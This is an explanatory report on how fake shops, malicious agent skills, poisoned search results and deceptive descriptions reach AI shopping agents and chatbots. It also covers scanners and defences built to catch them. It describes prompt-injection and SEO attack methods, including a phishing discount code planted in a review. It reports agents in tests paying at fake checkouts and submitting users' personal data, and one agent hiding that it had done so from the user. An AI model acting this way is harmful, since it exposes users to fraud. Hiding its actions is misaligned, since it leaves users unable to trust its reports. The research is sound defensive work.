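The "Sponsored" label made agents in the simulated shop slightly less likely to choose a product. With the label, a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time was chosen between 7.9% and 8.9% of the time. Sponsorship seemed to have the opposite effect in another experiment. According to Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026), researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 models on booking flights, and 15 of them favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases. The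 two results may be compatible, because an agent may discount other people's advertising but still promote its own platform's. In the flight study, the agents' platform stood to gain from the sponsored option, whereas in the simulated shop "Sponsored" was only a word on the page.

When agents deal directly with sellers, a fast reply can also sway them. ArnoldIT's *Smart Shopping* (2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft and Arizona State University, in which 100 AI customers bought from 300 businesses. The agents coped badly with long lists of search results and tended to take the first offer. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) reports that this gives a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. A fraudster with nothing to sell can easily reply first. The Microsoft team also tried six ways of manipulating the agents, and only Claude Sonnet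 4 resisted.

### How much a seller gains from better wording

Sellers control their product descriptions, and Allouah and colleagues tested how much rewriting one without lying could affect sales. They recorded what each agent bought in 200 trials, then picked one product at random from those with some sales. A second AI model saw the page and the sales figures and rewrote that product's description, under instructions not to invent features. They then repeated the same 200 trials with the new description.

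The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The new text had no statistically significant effect in three-quarters of the combinations of model and category, but its effect in some of the others was large. A phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a mousepad gained 21.8 with GPT-4.1.

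Most of these effects are much smaller than the effects of wording on tool selection, probably in part because a shop page gives the agent other things to compare. The rewriting was also honest and limited to one attempt, whereas the strongest attacks on tool selection tested many versions. An impostor can lie and try as many versions as it likes. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of research on influencing AI search, describes an automated attack called CORE that often moved a product to first place with four families of models, and that could make up reviews to do so. However, CORE's task was artificial because the model always received a fixed list of ten products with the attacker's in last place, so the result doesn't show that an agent would have found the product. According to *SCI-Defense* (2026), the most effective ranking attacks its researchers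 observed worked by making a better argument for the product rather than by a technical trick.

Affonso's simulation suggests that a marketplace has some control over how much sellers' manipulation harms buyers. It had six sellers of different quality, a platform and a shopping agent, which was a formula with biases taken from published measurements, not a live language model. Simple learning programs decided how aggressively the sellers wrote their descriptions, how much they bid for prominence and how the platform ranked them. When the platform ranked products by quality, manipulation increased buyers' benefit (the quality they got minus the price they paid) by about 9%, because the best sellers earned the most per sale and could afford the most persuasive descriptions. When the platform ranked purely by bids, manipulation reduced buyers' benefit by 69%.

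The first result is less reassuring about fraud because it depends on good sellers having the highest profit margins, and a fraudster who ships nothing has a higher margin than any of them. The simulation included bad products but no seller who kept the money without shipping anything. Ranking by quality would still help if the platform could measure quality in a way that such a seller couldn't fake.

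### Getting a fake into AI search results

An agent without a particular shop to use will usually search for one. An AI search engine retrieves web pages and writes an answer from them, often with links to its sources. To place a fake product in that answer, someone has to get a page retrieved and then get the model to use it.

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) tested whether text on web pages for nonexistent products could make commercial systems, including Bing and Perplexity, prefer those products. In one test, according to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, the added text raised the rate at which the AI recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The system was therefore already failing to notice that the camera was fake, and the attack made it favor the camera more often. The researchers controlled all the pages involved and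 tested only what happened after the system had retrieved them. A real attacker would also have to get the page into the search results.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, looked at both steps together, using pages that real spammers had made. The researchers, most of them at Fudan University in Shanghai, searched Google for 11,800 terms. Some were linked to illegal goods and services, and others were popular searches that spammers use as bait. From the top 50 results for each term, the team picked out 1,000 manipulated websites, 200 for each of five well-known tricks:

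- mixing copied legitimate text with illegal promotions
- redirecting visitors from a trusted site that the spammer has exploited
- cloaking, which here means giving search engines a different page from the one people see
- stuffing a page with popular search terms
- building networks of sites that link to each other

The team then put the same search terms to nine AI search systems, three times each, making 27,000 requests in all. An attack counted as successful if the spam site appeared among the sources of the final answer. The systems kept it out 99.78% of the time, so about 60 attempts succeeded. Most of the protection came from retrieval. Of the attacks that reached that stage, 98.2% failed there because the system didn't find the spam site. Sites that mixed copied text with promotions succeeded most often, though they failed 99.58% of the time across the nine systems. Cloaked sites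 came second, failing 99.84% of the time, and the other three kinds failed at least 99.96% of the time.

Cloaking is a particular risk in AI search because the system may judge the page made for search engines, while a user who follows the link sees a different one. The sites in the Fudan study aimed their cloaking at ordinary search engines, so the study doesn't show what would happen with a page designed to deceive shopping agents.

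The 99.78% is also weaker evidence of detection than it looks. Every site in the collection had already reached Google's top 50, but several of the AI systems used other search services, which may not have listed the same sites. ChatGPT blocked three-quarters of the attacks by not searching, often because the query concerned something illegal. That wouldn't protect someone making an ordinary request, such as for running shoes. The models were also old, mainly GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5.

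The same study found that newer tricks work better. AI search engines usually rewrite the user's question as search queries, which an attacker can guess and put on a page. In tests with 450 websites the researchers set up, this roughly doubled the rate of successful manipulation, and so did dividing the page's text into segments. The doubled rate may still be low, but both methods show that attackers can adapt to how AI search works.

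### Paid articles that look ordinary

The Fudan researchers tested old-fashioned spam, but a fake can also get into an answer through articles that look normal. Companies already sell such articles as generative engine optimisation (GEO), the practice of writing and placing web content so that AI search engines will use it.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, traced one of these operations in China. They made up a company and paid a GEO vendor to publish two articles promoting it. They then searched for the names of other clients promoted by the accounts that published the articles, and found more accounts that promoted the same clients at the same time or copied each other's titles. They identified 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms, with about 466,000 promotional articles. Many accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but the accounts on Bilibili, the main platform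 in the study, had a median of nine followers, so the articles were evidently not meant for followers.

The researchers asked nine Chinese and American AI assistants questions like those the articles answer, such as which brand of a product to buy. Between 4.5% and 20% of the cited web pages that the researchers could retrieve came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by accounts the researchers had identified. The higher one includes every page that mentioned the relevant client, some of which were probably independent. Across eight of the assistants, 52% of answers named the network's client and 68% named a leading brand in the same category.

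Those percentages don't prove that the articles worked, because the assistants might have named some of these clients anyway. Stronger evidence comes from Baidu's assistant Wenxin, which ranked road bikes in a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in two of three answers. The "king" was a client of the network, which had published 1,185 articles naming the brand. Of the 98 sources behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

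Most clients in the network sell ordinary goods, and a real bicycle company promoted with exaggerated articles is not an impostor. But the vendor also took money to promote a company that didn't exist. In March 2026, a consumer programme on Chinese national television showed another GEO service getting a fictitious product recommended as the best of its kind within days. A fraudulent shop could buy the same kind of promotion.

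Fooling an AI search tool may take much less than a large network. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, reports that researchers posted about an invented concept on websites that AI search tools often cite, and that four tools were citing it within a week. The researchers mostly failed with other topics, perhaps because an invented concept has no competing pages. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* describes Cornell University research that found a snippet of 11 to 15 words can be especially persuasive if it closely resembles the user's question. ToolHijacker also used wording similar to the user's question to get its fake tools into search results. The Cornell team worked with copies of Reddit content rather than the live site, so its results don't show whether moderators would have removed the snippets.

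### A fake Walmart and a fake bank

The agents in these ranking experiments were never asked to pay. In 2025 Guardio, a security company that sells scam protection, tested what an agent would do at a fake checkout. For the test, described in *Scamlexity*, its researchers used an AI website builder to imitate Walmart's online shop. They opened the fake shop in Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent, and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch.

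In some runs, the agent found the watch, put it in the basket, filled in the saved address and credit card details, and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it refused or asked the user to finish the checkout. Guardio didn't say how often each outcome occurred, so the test shows that the fraud was possible but not how likely it was.

The researchers also opened the fake shop's page themselves, so they tested only whether the agent would accept the shop, not whether it would find it or prefer it to the real Walmart. The agent could have compared the web address with Walmart's own. Comet automatically checked Google's list of dangerous websites, but the new shop wasn't on it.

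Guardio's second test used a real phishing page, a copy of Wells Fargo's login page that criminals had put online a few days earlier. The researchers emailed the user from an ordinary ProtonMail address, posing as an investment manager at the bank. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank, followed the link on its own, asked the user for their login details and helped fill in the form. Either the sender's address or the login page's address would have exposed the fraud.

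Guardio did not report how often agents were fooled. Wu and colleagues also started their agents on the fake page, and they did report rates. Even the most easily fooled of their six models completed the payment or other final action on only about a third of the scam sites, although nobody had told it to look for fraud.

### A discount code in a review

The next experiment left the agent to find the fake by itself. Kankaala's *Can AI Shopping Agents Be Trusted?* describes a simulated marketplace that the security company F-Secure modeled on Amazon and eBay. F-Secure's own shopping agent ran on Claude Haiku, a small and cheap model. The agent's memory held the user's name, address, date of birth, credit card details and the last four digits of their Social Security number.

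Kankaala asked the agent to compare prices and reviews and buy a spring coat, all automatically. One product's reviews included a friendly tip about a 30% discount code on another website. That website was a phishing page that asked for a name, date of birth and Social Security number in exchange for the code.

In 12 of 100 runs, the agent went to the page and submitted the details, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 7% to 20%. In the other 88 runs, it ignored the tip or made up a discount code. When the agent did submit the details, it almost never told the user, and usually reported only that it couldn't find the code or that the code didn't work.

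The review is a prompt injection, since it was written to get the agent to do something. But it worked by passing for a real customer's advice, and Kankaala found that the same agent didn't seem to fall for blunt commands to ignore its instructions. The agent could have noticed that the website didn't belong to the marketplace and that no shop needs a Social Security number to give a discount.

F-Secure, which sells security products, deliberately made its agent easy to fool by giving it vague instructions and using an older model. Kankaala argues that companies may well build agents this way to save money. That is a reasonable guess about cheap agents, but the 12% figure is not an estimate for shopping agents in general.

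### A fake deal and a fake company

Model choice made a much bigger difference in a test from November 2026. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) reports that nine AI models went Christmas shopping 6,156 times and bought an obviously fake deal 37% of the time. Claude Opus was the only model that never bought it. If each model had an equal share of the runs, the other eight bought the deal about 42% of the time on average.

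If the runs were split equally, each model had 684. If they were also independent, no purchases in 684 runs would suggest that Claude Opus would fall for the same deal less than about 0.5% of the time. This is strong evidence about that deal, but repeating one trick many times is little help in predicting how the model would handle another. Manic writes about preparing websites for AI agents and published the test on a website of his own and in a trade publication for search marketers.

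In another experiment, most models recommended a fake company almost every time, although recommending a company is a smaller step than buying from it. ConsumerAffairs reports that the marketing agency Fractl invented a company with no website, customers or history and listed it beside five real competitors in simulated search results. Six of the nine models recommended it in 94% to 100% of runs. Two others recommended it less often or added caveats. Claude Fable 5, the newest model tested, consistently left the fake company out, explaining that it could not verify the business.

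These rates aren't comparable with the rates at which agents picked a fake tool, because an agent that needs one tool has to reject all the others, while a model can recommend several companies in the same answer. A model that passed on everything in its search results would recommend the fake company 100% of the time without preferring it to any competitor. Fractl's result therefore shows that most of the models didn't screen out the fake company, but it doesn't show that they preferred it.

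The researchers had steered the models by putting the company in the search results. Claude Fable 5 detected from the same results that evidence was missing, so a model's ability to look for more matters less than it may seem. Nicole Franco of Fractl suggests looking for evidence of a company beyond a single favourable article, such as customer reviews and mentions in independent sources. An agent with a search tool could do that in seconds, although an attacker who has paid for hundreds of articles could fake that evidence too. Fractl, which works in digital marketing, has its own interest in how AI systems choose brands.

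Landymore reports that actual clones of shops have also appeared in chatbot answers, so the fake company's place in the search results was plausible.

### Would people have done better?

Neither Guardio nor F-Secure gave people the same task, so their tests can't show whether agents are easier to fool than people. Guardio says people have learned to recognise such frauds, but gives no figures. Kankaala accepts that a human shopper might well have followed the link to the discount code. A person would probably have hesitated to type in a Social Security number, but this is also untested.

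In Guardio's login test, the user was still present, but the agent's help may have made the fraud more convincing. People who open a suspicious email themselves can see the sender's address and decide whether to click. In this test, the agent read the email and opened the link, and the user saw only a familiar-looking login page that their own assistant had asked them to fill in.

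## Which impostors have reached agents and assistants in practice?

Researchers built most of the fakes in the shopping experiments, but criminals have also put fakes in front of agents and chatbots. The two best-documented cases are a campaign of malicious skills on ClawHub, the registry for the AI assistant OpenClaw, and cloned shops that appear in chatbots' answers.

### The ClawHavoc skills

In early February 2026, Koi Security published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, 341 of which it judged malicious. Koi attributed 335 of these to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc, because they used nearly identical methods. An OpenClaw assistant named Alex narrates Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026). According to SC Media, Alex did the audit with the researcher Oren Yomtov, who checked every finding.

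A typical ClawHavoc skill offered something useful, such as summaries of YouTube videos. The documentation looked professional, but under the heading "Prerequisites" the attackers claimed the skill needed an extra program. Windows users had to download a password-protected ZIP file, which keeps antivirus software from scanning its contents. Mac users had to paste a script into the Terminal, the window for typing commands. The script displayed a harmless-looking setup address while it decoded a hidden command that fetched the malware in two further steps.

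The Mac malware matched Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, the keys that developers use to log in to other machines, and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. One well-filled wallet would cover the rental fee for months, which may be why 111 of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools. The Windows malware could record keystrokes.

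Some of the six malicious skills outside the campaign didn't need a fake prerequisite. Two search tools for the betting site Polymarket appeared to work, but a line deep in their code let the attacker run commands on the user's computer. A supposed weather skill called "rankaj" read OpenClaw's configuration file, which can hold access keys, and sent the contents to an outside address.

### Near-identical names and few checks

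Koi counted 29 skills that imitated the name of ClawHub's command-line program, such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub". Most of the others had names that described a purpose, often followed by a random ending. For example, 29 were named "youtube-summarize" plus five random characters.

Extra copies take an attacker almost no effort, and some may remain if the registry removes the rest. They also make agents less likely to pick a genuine skill. If an agent had chosen at random among those 29 skills and one genuine one, it would have picked a fake 97% of the time (29 ÷ 30). Nobody has reported how agents chose among them, but with that many copies the attackers wouldn't have needed the carefully tuned descriptions that succeeded in the tool selection experiments.

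Publishing a skill was easy. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that the major community marketplaces require no security review. They contrast this with the ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024, each of which OpenAI reviewed before publication using automated and human checks. A plugin's code ran on its provider's servers, whereas a skill's code can run on the user's computer with the user's access rights. Writing a skill also takes little technical knowledge, because its main file consists of ordinary written instructions.

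Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), of the security company Snyk, warn in *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* that attackers can inflate a skill's download count, which a cautious user might check before choosing it. They saw numerous malicious skills with high counts before ClawHub removed the skills. Inflated counts also make it impossible to tell how many people installed the malware.

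### Why the counts differ

Published counts of malicious skills range from 76 to 1,184, although all of them concern February 2026.

| Source | Malicious skills | Skills examined | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, early February | 341 | 2,857 | All skills then on ClawHub |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 5 February | 76 | 3,984 | Only skills that the team confirmed by hand |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 | Over 10,700 | A continued scan of the growing registry |
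| Li and colleagues, later in 2026 | At least 1,184 | Not applicable | A tally for one campaign |

Koi's two figures differ mostly because ClawHub almost quadrupled in size in about two weeks. The number of malicious skills more than doubled, but their share fell from 11.9% to about 7.7%. If the later count includes the original 341, about 6% of the newly added skills were malicious (483 of roughly 7,850).

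The figure of 76 is low because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted only the cases they had time to verify, and they say it is not the total. Their scanners found at least one critical problem in 534 of the 3,984 skills (13.4%), and the team then examined some of these by hand. Koi's count of 341 lies between the 76 confirmed cases and the 534 flagged ones, so the two studies are compatible. The scanners found no critical problems in the 100 most popular skills on another registry, which suggests that they don't flag skills indiscriminately, though popular skills are an easy test.

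Beurer-Kellner and colleagues named eight confirmed malicious skills that people could still download on February 5. Four of those names are also on Koi's list: "base-agent", "bybit-agent", "clawhub1" and "polymarket-traiding-bot". The misspelling in the last name makes a coincidence unlikely.

Li and colleagues cite 1,184 skills for a coordinated credential-stealing campaign in February, evidently ClawHavoc. A running tally can include skills that the registry has already deleted, which probably explains some of the gap between this number and Koi's. Koi describes skills that were made as disguises from the start, although Li and colleagues call them "compromised", which might suggest that attackers had taken over other people's work.

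The highest share comes from the security company Bitdefender. Unit 42 (2026), Palo Alto Networks' research team, reports that Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first few weeks. This share depends on which skills Bitdefender analysed and when, so it doesn't contradict Koi's 11.9%.

None of these numbers is a count of attackers or victims. A single campaign accounts for 98% of the malicious skills in Koi's first audit, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that one party had used a program to generate more than 40. A few people with a script could therefore have produced most of the malicious skills on the registry.

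### What happened after February

ClawHub responded by scanning published skills, but Unit 42 still found five malicious ones available for download between February and May 2026. Unit 42 doesn't give the number of skills it examined, so the share that were malicious can't be calculated. ClawHub deleted all five after Unit 42 reported them.

Two of the five posed as assistants for users of TradingView, a charting website for investors. An account published them on May 17, more than three months after Koi's audit, and both used the same trick of a fake prerequisite. Another had the ClawHavoc malware at the start of a file padded with 22 megabytes of meaningless characters.

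The other two made money by controlling what agents did, without stealing passwords. A skill called "money-radar" offered to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges for users in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Whenever a user asked a financial question, the skill told the agent to download a list of about 60 products from the operator's website and always use the referral links in it. The operator could change the agent's advice at any time by editing the list.

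This resembles what the squatters did when they sent people to match.com with an affiliate code attached, except that those people had already decided to go there. With "money-radar", the agent recommended the product, and the user had no reason to suspect that a stranger had picked it. The products may have been real, but the skill was an impostor because it passed for an impartial adviser.

The last skill, "letssendit", had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet before a new token launched. The operator bought first, at the lowest price, and could then sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for genuine demand.

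Li and colleagues also report a much larger campaign that ran throughout July 2026 and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. It stole login keys from developers' computers and from machines that build and test software automatically. These machines may install the same software many times, so there could be far fewer than 1.7 million victims.

### A copied MCP server

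ClawHavoc skills mostly passed for genuine skills of their kind, but at least one attacker copied a particular company's tool. Postmark, a service that sends emails for businesses, had published the code for an MCP server that lets agents send email through it. Someone else put a copy on npm under the name "postmark-mcp", and it worked properly for 15 versions. In September 2025, Koi Security found that the next version added a line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside address. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week at the time.

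A developer who tested the package before the change would have found nothing wrong, and the agent could not have noticed the change from the tool's description. Emails still reached the right people. The attacker only had to trick somebody into installing a package that appeared to come from Postmark.

### Cloned shops in ChatGPT's answers

In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver reported that ChatGPT was sending shoppers to cloned websites. Jacobs describes cloned sites of two British retailers, the shoe and handbag company Russell & Bromley and the homeware chain Dunelm. According to Futurism's *ChatGPT caught recommending scam products*, the fake Russell & Bromley sites appeared when users asked ChatGPT for the brand's popular purses and bags. A shopper who asks about a brand by name might well assume that the answer comes from the brand's own website.

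Ask Silver attributes the fake Russell & Bromley sites to the brand's collapse. The retailer Next absorbed the business, but people still look for the brand's own shop, and a search can now turn up only clones or other retailers. This doesn't explain the Dunelm clones, because Dunelm is still trading and has its own website, which ChatGPT could have found.

These examples show that cloned shops reach ChatGPT's answers, but not how often. The brand-protection firm Podqi tried to measure that.

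### What Podqi counted as risky

In September 2026, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about the online shops, alternative sellers and regional websites of 151 brands. It collected 6,795 answers over two rounds and published the results in November. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) gives the most detailed account.

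Risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or about 9% overall. Podqi counted three kinds of site as risky:

- shops that pose as a known brand
- sellers of suspected counterfeits
- abandoned web addresses

Only the sites that pose as a brand are clearly impostors. A counterfeit seller may openly use its own name, and an abandoned address is harmless until somebody registers it. Podqi included abandoned addresses because a scammer could register one later, and the chatbot's old answer would then lead to a working fake site.

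The count included answers that mentioned a risky site only to warn against it. Of all the answers that mentioned a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% gave the link without comment and 9% advised against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that mentioned a risky site. Such answers made up 9% of the total, so the chatbots recommended a risky site in about 5% of all answers, or roughly 350 times.

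Focal News reports that Perplexity, in one answer, identified us-stussy.com as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and called it "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items". The brand's real address is stussy.com.

The results depended heavily on the question. When Podqi asked about international shipping or regional websites, 16% of the answers contained a risky site. Some brands had no regional shop, and the chatbots made one up, which is the same kind of error as inventing a package name. Famous brands had about half as many risky answers as smaller ones, probably because there is more reliable information about them online. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of questions and brands, and Podqi wrote its questions in advance rather than collecting them from real shoppers.

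The overall rate fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. The drop seems too large to be chance, but it needn't mean that the chatbots got better at avoiding fake shops, because a shop that goes offline can disappear from many answers at once.

Focal News, which draws on CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026), reports a much higher figure from Podqi's research, with more than 18% of answers drawing on a "fake, infringing or invalid" website. The most likely explanation for the gap is a broader definition, since "invalid" could cover any address that doesn't work, and an answer can draw on a page without presenting it as a shop. The 18% figure is therefore not good evidence that the problem doubled after September.

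In response to Podqi's findings, Google and OpenAI said they were continuing to improve the accuracy of their answers and their protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests but accepted that no system is perfectly accurate.

### Fake login pages

Netcraft, another company that protects brands, reported a similar test in *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026). In June 2026, it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retailers. It used a narrower definition, counting only links to live sites that attackers controlled. These appeared in 1.7% of 2,905 answers, or about 49. Of the 20,706 links in all the answers, 0.28%, or about 58, were malicious.

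In one case, the first link in Copilot's answer led to a copy of Wells Fargo's login page at wellfargoss.com. In another, an AI search tool recommended a fake website when asked about the official site of Kohl's, an American department store.

Netcraft's rate is probably lower than Podqi's because it excludes counterfeit sellers and abandoned addresses, and because large companies are easier for chatbots to get right. Perplexity had the worst results in both studies.

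Netcraft had published a much higher number in 2025, when 34% of the websites that AI assistants gave for companies didn't belong to those companies. But those assistants weren't browsing the web, and most of the wrong addresses were unregistered or unused, so the fall from 34% to 1.7% isn't an improvement. Netcraft argues that the danger has moved from invented addresses to existing fake sites that AI search tools find online, and predicts that attackers will increasingly write pages for those tools. Its examples support the first claim, but a fake site that appears in an AI answer may not have been written for AI search tools.

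There is better evidence that attackers are targeting AI in software development. Cyber Security News' *AI Tools Direct Users Phishing Sites* reports that criminals planted malicious code and fake APIs in GitHub repositories, and that these affected AI coding assistants.

### Who made the final choice?

Most of these impostors were made for people, and in most cases a person may have made the final choice.

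| Case | Type of impostor | Who made the final choice |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHavoc skills | Human-facing, but many probably with added instructions for agents | A person or an agent; the reports don't separate them |
| "money-radar" | Human-facing listing, with instructions for agents | The user decided whether to follow the agent's advice |
| "postmark-mcp" | Human-facing | Probably a developer |
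| Planted GitHub code | Possibly agent-tuned | A developer or a coding assistant |
| Cloned shops and login pages | Human-facing, as far as anyone has shown | The user, after a chatbot's suggestion |

ClawHavoc is the hardest to classify. Its prerequisite, with separate directions for Windows and Mac, looks like a trick for people, and Koi describes users following it. Unit 42, however, describes the same trick as an instruction to the agent, which can often run commands itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found prompt injection in 91% of the 76 skills they confirmed as malicious. They suggest that these passages prepare the agent to accept code that a person would reject. But the passages help the attacker only after someone has selected the skill. None of these reports shows that the attackers tested descriptions to find the ones agents prefer.

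These studies also include no confirmed case of a fake shown only to agents. Their methods would easily miss one, though, because an investigator using an ordinary browser might see only the harmless page and record the site as safe.

The biggest gap in these investigations is that none documents a loss from a purchase that an agent completed alone. Podqi's results don't show how many people clicked on a risky link or how many paid. Agents do buy from fakes in controlled tests, such as the one Manic published. Real losses may be rare because few people let agents pay without asking first. They could also be going unnoticed, since a card payment can look the same to a bank whether the customer or an agent typed in the number.

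Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection and benefit if customers worry about fakes, which is a reason to be careful with broad categories such as "risky". Koi, Snyk and Palo Alto Networks sell security software, Podqi and Netcraft protect brands, and Ask Silver checks for scams. Palo Alto Networks also sells Koi's product. The ClawHavoc evidence is easier to trust because Koi published the names of all 341 skills and the digital fingerprints of the malware, so others could check its findings. Podqi's percentages depend more on its own judgement of which shops were risky.

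## Can screening or more careful agents keep impostors out?

A registry can remove an impostor before any agent sees it, and an agent can reject one that gets through. ClawHub scanned its skills after the ClawHavoc campaign, but Unit 42 still found five malicious skills there. Larger tests show what scanners tend to miss and how many genuine items they flag by mistake.

### Checking names and code

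The simplest check compares each new name with the names already in the registry and flags close matches. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent in testing confused ClawHub with an npm package called "clawdhub" and installed the package. A similarity check would flag this pair, which differs by one letter, but it couldn't determine who owned the second name. It would also miss most of the ClawHavoc skills, because names like "youtube-summarize" don't imitate existing ones.

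Code scanners look for suspicious patterns, such as a command that reads a password file. Skills are awkward to scan because the harmful part may be an instruction in plain English. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillGate*, combined pattern matching with a language model that reads the suspicious passages:

1. SkillGate compares the skill's text with 530 patterns. If nothing matches, the skill passes.
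2. If something matches, a small language model reads up to 20 excerpts around the matches and judges whether the skill is safe, suspicious or malicious.
3. Depending on the verdict and the model's confidence, SkillGate installs the skill, warns the user, sets the skill aside for review or blocks it.

Yang and colleagues tested it on 1,500 harmless skills from public collections and 150 handmade malicious ones. They gave some of the rival scanners an advantage by choosing those scanners' settings based on what worked best on the test itself.

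| Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawVet (54 patterns) | 89% | 50% |
| SkillScanner, medium severity and above | 47% | 17% |
| SkillScanner with a language model | 18% | 0.7% |
| SkillGate's patterns alone | 90% | 27% |
| SkillGate | 77% | 1.1% |
| SkillGate's language model reading every file in full | 80% | 1.8% |

The language model removed nearly all the false alarms, but it also approved about 20 malicious skills that the patterns had flagged. Another 15 malicious skills never reached the model because they matched no pattern. Reading only excerpts reduced the text the model processed by 77%, and a check took 0.8 seconds on average.

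Real attacks would probably get past SkillGate more often than the handmade ones did. Yang and colleagues assumed that an attacker doesn't know about SkillGate, but they published the program and all its patterns. Anyone can run a malicious skill through it and reword the skill until it passes.

Hossain and colleagues tested scanners on 78 confirmed malicious skills from ClawHub, including some from ClawHavoc, and 22 harmless ones. The scanner ClawScan flagged 29 of the 78, and the malware-checking service VirusTotal flagged 15. Both did badly when the attack was in the instructions rather than the code. Of 19 skills with prompt injection, ClawScan flagged three and VirusTotal flagged none.

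The researchers' own system, SkillVetBench, has a language model read each skill in full, then runs some of the suspicious ones on an isolated machine. It flagged all 78 malicious skills and none of the 22 harmless ones, but 22 is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 13%. The isolated runs confirmed only six skills as malicious, and the other 72 remained suspicious.

The results also depended on which language model the system used to read the skills. Across four models, the share of skills in which the system reported a vulnerability ranged from 35% to 95%. If the researchers used the same 100 skills for this comparison, the system with the 95% rate must have reported a vulnerability in at least 17 of the 22 harmless ones.

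Even a correct warning may have no effect. Both VirusTotal and OpenClaw's scanner had marked a skill called "update" as suspicious. When Hossain and colleagues asked an agent with this skill to do a routine version check, it tried to install an unrelated trading program. The installation failed only because the agent lacked administrator rights.

### Why most alarms can be false

A scanner with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong most of the time if impostors are rare. Suppose a registry has 10,000 listings, 100 of them impostors, and a detector catches 95% of impostors but wrongly flags 2% of genuine items. These figures are invented. The detector raises:

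- 100 × 0.95 = 95 correct alarms
- 9,900 × 0.02 = 198 false alarms

Only 95 of the 293 alarms, or 32%, are right. In general:

**share of alarms that are right = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)**

Here p is the share of listings that are impostors, d is the share of impostors that the detector catches, and f is the share of genuine items it wrongly flags. In Yang and colleagues' test, where one skill in eleven was malicious, about 88% of SkillGate's alarms were correct. In the invented registry, the same d and f would give 77 correct alarms and 112 false ones, so 41% would be correct. With ClawVet's rates, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.

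A registry that automatically deleted everything the invented detector flagged would therefore remove twice as many genuine items as impostors. It could instead have people review the 293 flagged listings out of 10,000, but the reviewers would need to see more than the descriptions, since Dai and colleagues' best fakes didn't look suspicious to people either.

Five impostors would also remain, and attackers can submit many versions. If each of 29 versions had an independent 5% chance of getting through, there would be a 77% chance that at least one did. Similar versions are less independent, and a registry that catches one can search for the others.

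*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability. Most of those skills were presumably written carelessly rather than maliciously, so a scanner that reports every vulnerability would make impostors hard to find among thousands of honest mistakes.

### Descriptions with nothing to detect

Code scanners can't detect some impostors. A tool's harmful code may run on its maker's server, and a shop that never ships its orders needs no harmful code. In those cases, a detector has to judge the impostor's text.

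Dai and colleagues tested four existing detectors, and a fifth they had adapted for the purpose, on fake tool descriptions. Three of the five caught every description with a tag marking it as important. ToolHijacker's commands got past the existing detectors in more than 90% of cases, but the adapted one caught 85.3% of them. The descriptions from the researchers' own search read like ordinary documentation, and none of the five detectors flagged more than 4.25% of them.

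Measuring how natural the text sounds doesn't help much either. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared genuine tool descriptions with ones a language model tuned to win an agent's choice. The tuned descriptions were slightly more predictable on average, so a filter for strange text would have let them through. They were also much longer, and length combined with predictability separated the two groups fairly well. But a filter based on length would also flag honest developers' tools if they followed Anthropic's advice to describe them at length, and attackers could evade it by writing shorter descriptions.

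### Why defences against prompt injection help only in part

Defences against prompt injection can work well when one tool's description contains instructions that affect how an agent uses another. For example, a calendar tool's description might include an instruction to email every invoice to a certain address. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) describes Tool-Guard, a defence that checks a proposed action before the agent carries it out. If the action looks suspicious, the agent plans again with the tools separated, so that one tool's description can't influence the use of another. Tool-Guard reduced the success of such attacks to a negligible level and used 1.5 times as many tokens.

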